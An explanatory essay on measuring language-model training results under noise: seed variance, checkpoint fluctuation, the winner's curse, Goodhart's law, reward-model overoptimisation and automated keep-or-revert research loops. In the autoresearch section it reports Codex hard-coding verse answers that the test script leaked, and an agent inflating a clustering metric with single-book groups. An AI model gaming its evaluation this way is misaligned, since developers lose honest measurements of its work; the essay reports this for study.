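A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training, it typically sets the initial values of the weights being trained and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models, and the size of the difference can't be calculated from one model's answers.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tried to make models reason in Greek. For weeks they compared data sets and training recipes by single runs, and they built five more data sets to raise a score that stayed flat. Late in the project, they trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, with no randomness in decoding, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent.

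The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured. They estimated the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at about twice that. Five conclusions they had already written down no longer held.

The scores look more like two normal runs and one failure than ordinary scatter. The weak model's logic score was about 20 points below the others', and it left out the requested answer line on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two. Other measurements hardly differed between the three models, which all reasoned in Greek, typically for between 132 and 152 words. The noise floor therefore depends on the measurement, and a developer cannot apply one benchmark's noise floor to another.

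The standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from only three runs of one model, so it is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Their result shows that seed noise can exceed sampling error in fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide to how large seed noise usually is.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared many more runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and pretraining looked steadier. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose training loss had spiked. Models of the same size still often gave different answers to individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing will therefore narrow the interval less for separately trained models than for neighbouring checkpoints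 of one run, which share most of their training.

A developer comparing two recipes can use the threshold from *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). In that study, a difference in the main averages counts only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the threshold is about $2.8\,\sigma$. With the Greek project's standard deviation of 4.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points to meet the threshold.

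Repeating each recipe lowers the threshold, but slowly. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$, the number of runs needed for each recipe is about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\alpha = 1.96$ is the usual 95 per cent standard and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Verma works this out for a standard deviation of 5 points: 16 runs per recipe for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Few developers can afford that.

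Many decisions don't require accounting for seed noise. When a developer is choosing between two existing checkpoints, it doesn't matter whether the worse one had a bad recipe or a bad seed, because the effect on users is the same. Seed noise matters when the developer blames the recipe for the drop or expects a better result from going back and retraining.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

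Scores also vary within a single run, because each update changes the weights slightly and some answers change from right to wrong or back. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation across many open models in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. Anyone comparing single checkpoints could have reported a gain or loss of that size by choosing when to stop training.

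Whether such fluctuation matters depends on how far apart the models being compared are. Heineman and colleagues define the noise of a benchmark as the standard deviation of one model's score over its final checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. They define its signal as the largest difference between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the models' average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

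$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\operatorname{sd}(\text{final checkpoints})\,/\,\bar c},$$

where $m_j$ is the score of model $j$, $\bar m$ the average over models and $\bar c$ the average over the final checkpoints. Suppose models range from 40 to 52 per cent on a benchmark, and one model's late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If both averages are 46, the ratio is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15.

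Heineman and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often it leads to correct decisions. Developers often try several data mixtures on small models and use the best one for a large model. The researchers took models trained on 25 different collections of text and counted how often the small models ranked two collections in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models did. In a study that covered 30 benchmarks in all, the ratio correlated with the share of correct decisions at $R = 0.791$. Neither signal (the spread between models' scores) nor noise (how much each score fluctuates) correlated well alone. A benchmark can rank models reliably only if the spread is large relative to the fluctuation.

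They then tested three ways of improving a benchmark:

- Dropping the noisiest parts. MMLU consists of many subject tests, and the 16 with the highest ratios gave 2.6 per cent better decision accuracy than the full set. Subject tests with many mislabelled questions were common among the noisy ones.
- Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints instead of using the last one. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent.
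- Replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. On GSM8K the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and on MBPP, a set of programming problems, from 2.0 to 41.8. Decisions improved on 90 per cent of the benchmarks.

Switching from accuracy to loss helped most on mathematics and coding problems that small models fail outright, because accuracy doesn't show their progress on these problems. Loss is less informative about a finished model, which has to write the answer itself.

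Adding questions did not always help. A selection of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large. More questions reduce sampling error, but not the variation in score caused by the weights changing between checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. This is the most useful result for a developer who can do only one run, because scoring its existing checkpoints shows which benchmarks are likely to vary between runs and takes far less compute than training new models.

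A correlation across benchmarks shows which ones are noisy, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. These were also pretraining runs of small models. In fine-tuning, where one of three Greek runs failed, the late checkpoints of a successful run might not show that another seed would do much worse.

### Estimating a noise floor without repeating the run

These results suggest a procedure for a developer with one run, its saved checkpoints and the answers to every question.

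1. Hold the test fixed. Use the same questions, prompts, decoding settings and answer-marking script for both checkpoints.
2. Score one checkpoint twice. Any difference is noise by construction, and a large one points to a fault in the test.
3. Compare the two checkpoints question by question and compute the paired standard error, grouping questions that share a document.
4. Score between 5 and 20 checkpoints from the end of the run. If the scores rise or fall steadily, subtract that trend, then take the standard deviation $s$ of what remains.
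5. Combine the two as $1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + s^2}$. Treat a change smaller than this as unproven.
6. Look for an estimate of seed noise from smaller runs with a similar recipe, and use it only for claims about the recipe.

The first step is to keep the test method the same, because differences in method can outweigh everything else. Verma has two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 500 questions per data set, that give averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, and he has not found the cause. The possibilities he lists include the answer-marking code, the description of the search tool and the state of the search index. In another case, training appeared to raise a model's score by 16.7 points with one decoding setting and lower it by 23.6 with another.

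*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is known to be zero. Scoring one checkpoint twice is a simple version of this test.

Heineman and colleagues found that the standard deviation estimated from five checkpoints was usually less than twice the true one. With 20 checkpoints, the estimate was within 20 per cent of the true value for 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages. That check is lenient, because the 20 checkpoints were among the 30 used to calculate the "true" value.

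The combined figure is slightly too wide because it counts decoding noise twice, once between questions and once between checkpoints. Indirect estimates can be off by much more. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of design choices in small models, first estimated the standard error of each choice's effect on the loss from the spread of the effects, assuming that most choices made no difference. This gave 0.0102. Repeated runs later gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 for a single run. With one seed, each effect is the difference between two averages of eight runs, so its standard error should have been only about 0.0018. The first estimate was more than five times too high and could have hidden real effects.

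In the invented run, suppose the last five checkpoints scored 65.2, 63.6, 64.8, 63.0 and 64.0 per cent on long documents. Their standard deviation is 0.9 points. Suppose also that 50 answers changed between right and wrong, which gives a paired standard error of 1.4. The noise floor is then

$$1.96\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 3.3 \text{ points},$$

and the 4-point drop exceeds it. The five checkpoints average 64.1, so the developer did not simply stop at a bad moment.

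With 140 changed answers instead of 50, the floor would be 4.9 points and the drop would be smaller than that. Clustering could have a similar effect. If the 500 questions cover only 50 documents and the grouped standard error is one and a half times the simple one, the floor rises from 3.3 to 4.5 points. In either case, the test is too small to show whether the model was damaged. The sensible next step is to add questions about new documents and have both checkpoints answer each question several times.

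If the noise floor in the other nine domains is also about 3.3 points, their gains of 1 to 3 points are all below it. A developer who dismisses the drop as noise cannot also count each of those gains as real. Testing ten domains at once also makes a false alarm in at least one of them more likely.

If the drop exceeds the floor, the developer can conclude that this checkpoint does worse than the starting model on this kind of question. To conclude that the recipe caused the drop, the developer would also need to know how much the long-document score varies between seeds. If that standard deviation were as large as the 4.4 points in the Greek project, a second run of the same recipe could easily show no drop.

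## Choosing the best checkpoint by its score

A developer who has saved 20 checkpoints from a run will usually test them all and keep the one with the highest score. This is a sensible way to choose, but the winning score is a poor estimate of the checkpoint's quality because part of the top score tends to come from luck, an effect called the winner's curse. The checkpoint that Verma picked for its peak scores was probably an example.

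### Why the highest score exaggerates

Call the score a checkpoint would average on an unlimited supply of similar questions its true quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across the 20 checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes the test once, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 points moves its score up or down. Measured from the average checkpoint, a score is

$$s = q + \varepsilon,$$

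where $q$ is quality and $\varepsilon$ is luck.

Each checkpoint's expected luck is zero before the scores are sorted, but the top scorers' expected luck is positive, because both quality and luck can raise a score. Luck varies twice as much as quality here, so the top scorers are mostly there because of luck.

To work out how much of a high score is quality, the developer needs the slope of the line that best predicts $q$ from $s$. This slope is the covariance of $q$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$. Because luck is unrelated to quality, the covariance is just the variance of quality, $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For normally distributed quality and noise, this gives

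$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, s.$$

The fraction is called the shrinkage factor. Here it is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so only a fifth of any lead is real.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 4.2 points better than the average checkpoint. On average, only a fifth of that lead, about 0.8 points, is a true advantage, and the rest is luck.

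Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is still right, since no other checkpoint has a higher expected quality, but reporting a gain of 4.2 points would be a mistake. The same calculation can be used to see the effect of more checkpoints or a better test.

| Checkpoints | Noise (points) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
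| 20 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Testing five times as many checkpoints raises the highest score by 1.4 points, but raises the true quality of the checkpoint chosen by only 0.3. Halving the noise in the scores lowers the highest score but leads to a better checkpoint being chosen.

Only noise that differs between checkpoints has this effect, so a hard set of questions that all 20 share does not add to it.

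### How large the exaggeration gets

The same arithmetic applies whenever someone keeps the best of several noisy results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, which were scored on a small selection set. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang then tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

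The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of four settings. Hu and Tang had registered this comparison before the first run.

The exaggeration can hide a complete lack of progress. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

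Their formula extends the one above to candidates that share part of their noise. For changes kept in the first round with 16 questions, it predicted an average exaggeration of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1, but predictions for individual settings were off by up to 6 points. The candidates were instructions, which are much easier to vary than weights, so a developer with 20 checkpoints and 500 questions should expect a smaller effect.

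### Luck and the other forms of Goodhart's law

A larger test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't fix a test that rewards the wrong thing. That problem is the more familiar meaning of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once it is optimised. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four varieties, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The training examples in this table are invented.

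| Variety | What goes wrong | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, for instance by noise, and selection favours the difference too | A developer keeps the luckiest of 20 checkpoints |
| Extremal | Proxy and goal go together over the usual range but not at the extremes | Fuller answers are usually better, so a reward for length improves them at first and then fills them with padding |
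| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Strong models lay out their working neatly, so a developer trains a weak model to do so, and its answers stay wrong |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A supplier paid by benchmark score slips the benchmark's questions into the training data |

The winner's curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The shrinkage factor is that correction. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since the behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

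Testing on new questions reveals whether a checkpoint was lucky or had memorised answers. It does not reveal padding if the new test also rewards length, so detecting padding requires a different kind of measurement. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest rate on a misalignment test faces both kinds of problem.

### When more selection makes things worse

In the worked example, picking from more checkpoints always helped a little. But selecting by an imperfect judge's scores can also do harm, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when that harm begins.

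They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each prompt and the proxy picked its favourite, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. As $n$ grew, the gold model's score for the chosen answers at first rose and later fell. The curve was

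$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it is 1.02 at $n = 20$, peaks at 1.25 near $n = 1{,}400$ and falls to 1.16 at $n = 60{,}000$.

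Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that a proxy trained on more comparisons gave better true scores and less over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or other varieties of Goodhart's law are involved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the noise distribution alone can cause such a fall. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true values, then among the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with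 a worse true value. In a benchmark, such an error might be a rare grading bug that gives a broken checkpoint full marks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In these methods, the curve for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the problem.

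Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and $K$ the divergence the developer allows, the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and may make the model worse. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in data, from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, raises the attainable gain by only about 9 per cent. The formula fitted the experiments closely, with $R^2$ between 97 and 99 per cent, though they again used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people.

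These results concern a learned judge selecting answers, so they do not carry over directly to choosing checkpoints by a fixed benchmark. They do suggest that the danger grows with the amount of selection. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints is weak selection, and the main risk is that the winner scored highest by luck. Training for thousands of steps against a reward, or running hundreds of automated experiments against one benchmark, exploits the proxy's flaws much more.

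### What repeated looks at a test give away

Developers usually test many recipes on the same development set, and each score gives them some information about its particular questions. Suppose a mathematics set happens to contain many questions about percentages. A data mixture with more percentage problems scores higher, so the developer keeps it and builds the next mixture on it. Through this process, called adaptive overfitting, the recipe gradually comes to suit the test questions better than it suits mathematics in general, even though nobody has trained on those questions.

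Two methods from 2015 limit how much information about held-out data leaks through repeated scoring. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, lets people query the data many times but filters the answers. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, rounds the published score and updates it only when a new entry beats the best so far.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter Ladder that answers only "improved" or "not improved". The developer's whole knowledge of the test is then a string of yeses and noes. If $T$ is the number of looks allowed, there are at most $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories up to the $j$-th improvement. With $n$ test questions, the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

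$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta_j$. For 50 looks, seven improvements, 5,000 questions and 95 per cent confidence overall, the limit grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 questions, as in the invented run, the same formula gives 7.5 and 14.9 points.

Those guarantees cover the worst case, and results in practice have usually been much better. Bertran and colleagues cite two large checks from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but most improvements on the old ones carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting. However, a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting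 was common in the tuning of training settings. It was usually mild, but sometimes it led to a choice worse than the default.

One possible explanation is that successful recipes are simple. Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents on eight data sets. An "explorer" agent improved a model step by step while watching its score on a validation set. A second agent then had to reproduce the result from a description of at most 32 tokens, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code. For 38 of 41 improvements, it matched the explorer's result to within 5 per cent or beat it. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular questions. Explorers told only whether the score had improved did as well as those that saw full scores.

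When the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means, the agents sometimes overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out one. Short descriptions failed to reproduce all 38 of these results.

These gaps are smaller than the 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang measured, probably mostly because the tests were larger. The validation sets in the agent study had at least 5,000 examples, while the worst loops used 16 questions. Many practical projects use test sets between these sizes. In *MAGNET*, Kim and Park (2026) describe using one set of 592 videos to choose among about 5,000 configurations of a video safety classifier. The final version missed none of the unsafe videos in that set. They report checks such as leaving out one type of video at a time, but they also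 warn that reusing the set risks adaptive overfitting and recommend a separate set for final results.

### Keeping or reverting on one number

The keep-or-revert loop is the purest form of selection by one metric. It tries a change, keeps it if the metric improves, and undoes it otherwise. The best-known version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a human writes instructions in one file and an AI agent may edit only the training script, while the data preparation code stays fixed.

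In each experiment, an agent makes an edit and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, so about a hundred experiments fit into a night. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes the score as validation loss per byte of text, so changing the tokeniser does not distort it. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it.

Such a loop repeats the winner's curse at every step, and the chance of mistaking luck for improvement grows as it runs. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs of similar loops. In the first two iterations, 70 per cent of changes improved the metric, by an average of 3.6 per cent. From the sixth iteration on, 43 per cent of changes improved it, by an average of 0.3 per cent. When real effects shrink and the noise stays the same, the shrinkage factor falls, and more of each apparent gain is luck.

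A lucky score can also block progress. Suppose the current version has a true score of 60 but got 64 on the development set by luck. If a new version with a true score of 62 gets 62, the loop reverts it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause. They tried drawing new questions in every round in one setting, and it did not improve the final result.

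An agent may also affect the metric in ways its designer never considered. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on a real product task, which was to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in an error-filled speech transcript and divides the transcript by verse. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs, starting from an empty program, with up to 30 experiments or an hour per run. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better.

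Codex finished at 0.007 on average and Claude Code at 0.078. Both had invented much the same general method and were fairly close after 13 experiments, when Claude Code stopped. Codex went on to write special cases for individual recordings. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The test script made hard-coding easy by printing the correct verses after every failure, and it scored the agents on the same recordings they were working on.

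For a second round, the researchers set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, stopped printing the answers, told both agents about the held-out set, and separated the runs from one another. The hard-coded verses disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

Codex's programs recognised and divided verses in the held-out recordings better than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers had expected Codex's to do poorly. Yet Codex's full score was worse, at 0.251 against 0.121, entirely because one of its programs accepted a recording that was not recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. With three runs per agent on one task, the results are weak evidence about the two products in general, but they show that a single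 total can mislead because of how it is constructed, even when nobody games it.

A team at Amazon ran more than 220 such experiments over twelve weeks on two systems for recommending books. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists "metric fixation" among the recurring failures. One case was an extremal failure in a working system that sorted books into nested groups, with the similarity of the books within a group as its main metric. The agent found it could raise this metric by allowing more and smaller groups, until the deepest ones often held a single book and were useless for browsing.

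The team limited the number of levels and added two other criteria, genre purity and typical group size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no version met all three targets, though a loop scored only on similarity would have appeared to improve steadily. Chandran and colleagues concluded that no setting would reconcile the conflicting goals, so a human designed a separate processing step instead.

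Their other system is a mild example of the winner's curse. Its metric was how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. On the best of 11 test dates, the new model scored 6.90 per cent, 1.82 times the hand-tuned baseline of 3.79 per cent. Its average over all 11 dates was 6.18 per cent, or 1.63 times the baseline. The improvement is large either way, but the average is the better forecast for the next date.

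*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn ran a loop of this kind on 100 production pipelines. Each round typically ran four experiments from the same current best model, and the system chose a winner only after all had finished. After the search, the final winner beat the original model in 28 of the 100 pipelines on held-out data that the search had not used, which is perhaps the most useful figure for setting expectations.

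Selection did not inflate this figure, because the held-out data was used only at the end. The figure may still include some lucky cases, since a model no better than the original has an even chance of scoring slightly higher. Ray and colleagues also caution that gains in offline tests may not carry over to real users.

### Practical defences

The most dependable defence is to test the winner on new questions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the search had never used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large for judging small gains, which would take a few hundred questions. The test also works only once, because trying the runner-up on the same questions turns them into a development set.

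A minimum margin means keeping a change only if its gain exceeds a set amount, as Chandran and colleagues required in their more expensive system. Hu and Tang derive the best margin for a single decision with independent noise. If the average proposed change has a true effect of $\mu$, true effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the margin is

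$$-\mu\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

If the average change does 1 point of harm, with $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, a change's measured gain must exceed 4 points before the change is more likely to help than hurt. If changes are neutral on average, any measured gain is enough.

Over whole runs, however, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested beat keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 questions, runs that used a margin calibrated in advance ended 2.1 points lower on average, a difference that could be chance. A conventional significance test lowered the final score on one task by 7 to 12 points because it rejected real improvements. A margin is therefore better suited to the final decision to replace a working model than to every small step of a search. It also rejects changes that temporarily lower the score before improving it.

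Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints before choosing reduces the noise. Suppose the developer divides the 20 checkpoints into four blocks of five, and quality barely changes within a block but varies between blocks with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the noise is independent, averaging cuts it from 2 points to 0.9 and raises the shrinkage factor from 0.2 to 0.56. The winning block then appears 1.4 points above average and is truly about 0.8 above. The developer gets about as good a checkpoint as before, but the winning score is too high by 0.6 points instead of more than 3. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same questions, so they share some of the noise.

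Finally, the developer can limit the number of looks at the score and write the limit down before the search begins. The one-bit Ladder study suggests that each look can also reveal less without hurting the search, since its agents did just as well without seeing the actual scores. Ji and Ding suggest discarding weak ideas before they reach the test. In their system, the agent proposes several changes, a language model compares them, and only the most promising one gets a training run. Late in a search, the model's comparisons were right only 57 per cent of the time, but this rose to 84 per cent when it could see the outcomes of similar past attempts.

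## Building a multi-domain test suite and a decision rule

A developer who tests ten domains has to make one decision from ten scores. In the invented run, a developer who picks the decision rule after seeing the scores can justify either keeping or discarding the new model. It is safer to list the domains, choose tests for each, set some tests aside and write down the rule, all before the run starts.

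### From domains to tests

The test suite should cover the abilities the developer wants to improve and the abilities the run must not damage. If the developer of the invented run was training for mathematics and reasoning, the other eight domains belong in the second group. That group is harder to get right because nobody is working on those abilities.

Hugging Face chose its tests for SmolLM3 based on what the model was for. It was meant to run on phones and handle several languages, mathematics, code and long documents, so the developers added tests of each of these skills to a general set on knowledge and common sense. These tests didn't cover a feature that lets users choose whether SmolLM3 answers directly or reasons first. Following an idea from the Qwen team, the developers built a test of whether the model obeyed that choice throughout a conversation. An early version of the model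 failed badly after the first turn, and they corrected this with new training data.

The suite that Ettinger and colleagues built for the OLMo 3 base models is one of the best documented. It has 43 tasks, about four times as many as the OLMo 2 suite. To group the tasks, the team collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open models and repeatedly merged the tests that ranked those models most alike. They decided by hand when to stop merging, and moved a few tests so that each group used one format. This produced six clusters: multiple-choice science, other multiple-choice questions, written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

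A developer who changes the training data to improve coding usually wants to improve it in general, so the average over a cluster of seven coding tests measures the effect better than any one of them. But none of the six clusters is devoted to honesty, tool use or long documents, so the developer in the invented run would need further tests for those.

Ettinger and colleagues also checked each test's signal-to-noise ratio. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do, because no other test in the suite measures this. But they took it out of the coding average because its noise would have swamped the other scores.

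Whether a test is too noisy depends on how a developer uses it. Hugging Face dropped SIQA, a test of social common sense, from its small experiments, while Ettinger and colleagues kept it in a different format. Hugging Face also used 1,000 questions from most benchmarks to save time, while Ettinger and colleagues switched from 1,000-question samples to full sets to reduce noise.

Hugging Face advises that, before relying on any of these scores, developers check that the suite reproduces the published results of known models and read some answers by hand to see that the marking script extracts them correctly.

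### Setting tests aside

The simplest way to create a held-out set is to reserve some questions from each benchmark. This protects against tuning to particular questions, but not against tuning to the benchmark's format or style. Ettinger and colleagues therefore reserved four whole benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, mathematics, coding and mixed reasoning, and did not run OLMo 3 on them until development was over.

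The results were mostly reassuring. From OLMo 2 to OLMo 3, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the mathematics tests used in development and 7.6 on the held-out one. In coding, it gained 19.2 and 13.6 points, respectively. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the model clearly also improved on tests the developers had not been watching.

One held-out test cannot represent a whole domain, though. On the development tests in mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 54.7 and Gaperon 8B, a model from another project, scored 16.9. On the held-out mathematics test, Gaperon led 34.1 to 23.7. A developer who saw such a reversal would need more mathematics tests before deciding which model was better.

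### Combining the scores is a choice

Marin compared six base models on 19 tests, including two versions of its own 32-billion-parameter model. These versions, Bison and Mantis, came from the same checkpoint but had different final training phases. Marin reported each model's average score, mean rank (lower is better) and mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank averages a value of 1 for each test where the model comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, 1/3 where it comes third and so on. The final column of the table gives each model's lowest score on any test.

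| Model | Average score | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 12B | **68.6** | 3.68 | 0.38 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 3.16 | **0.54** | **30.4** |
| Marin 32B (Mantis) | 65.2 | **3.05** | 0.44 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.1 | 3.37 | 0.39 | 17.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 3.89 | 0.34 | 12.7 |
| Marin 32B (Bison) | 63.0 | 3.68 | 0.39 | 10.4 |

Three different models lead, depending on the method. Nemotron Nano leads in the average only because of MATH, on which it scored 68.3 and the runner-up scored 36.3. Without MATH, Qwen would lead with 69.9 against 68.6.

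Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so those 32 points count the same as a lead of a tenth of a point. Mantis does well on mean rank because it is seldom far from the top. Qwen came first on seven tests and last on four. This pattern does well on reciprocal rank because a first place scores much more than any other.

A model's mean rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. If Marin had left Bison out, Qwen would have had a better mean rank than Mantis, 2.68 against 2.74, with no change in either model's scores. Bison beats Qwen on nine tests and beats Mantis on six, so including it worsens Qwen's mean rank more.

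In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models by accuracy, speed and output length in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of two models already in the ranking.

Majority voting, which picks the model that wins on more metrics, avoids this problem but can rank models in a circle. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A keep-or-revert loop that used this rule could go through three versions and return to the first, recording an improvement each time.

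A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections underlies both problems. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the order of two options depends only on how the voters compare those two. In practice, the rankings may have enough structure to avoid these problems. For instance, majority voting never ranks models in a circle if they can be arranged in a line so that, for each metric, models rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked one in either direction. All 57 subjects had this structure in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tried.

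A developer who compares only the old and new versions has two options, so a single majority vote across domains can't produce a cycle. But the hypothetical run would win that vote by nine domains to one, however large the drop in the tenth.

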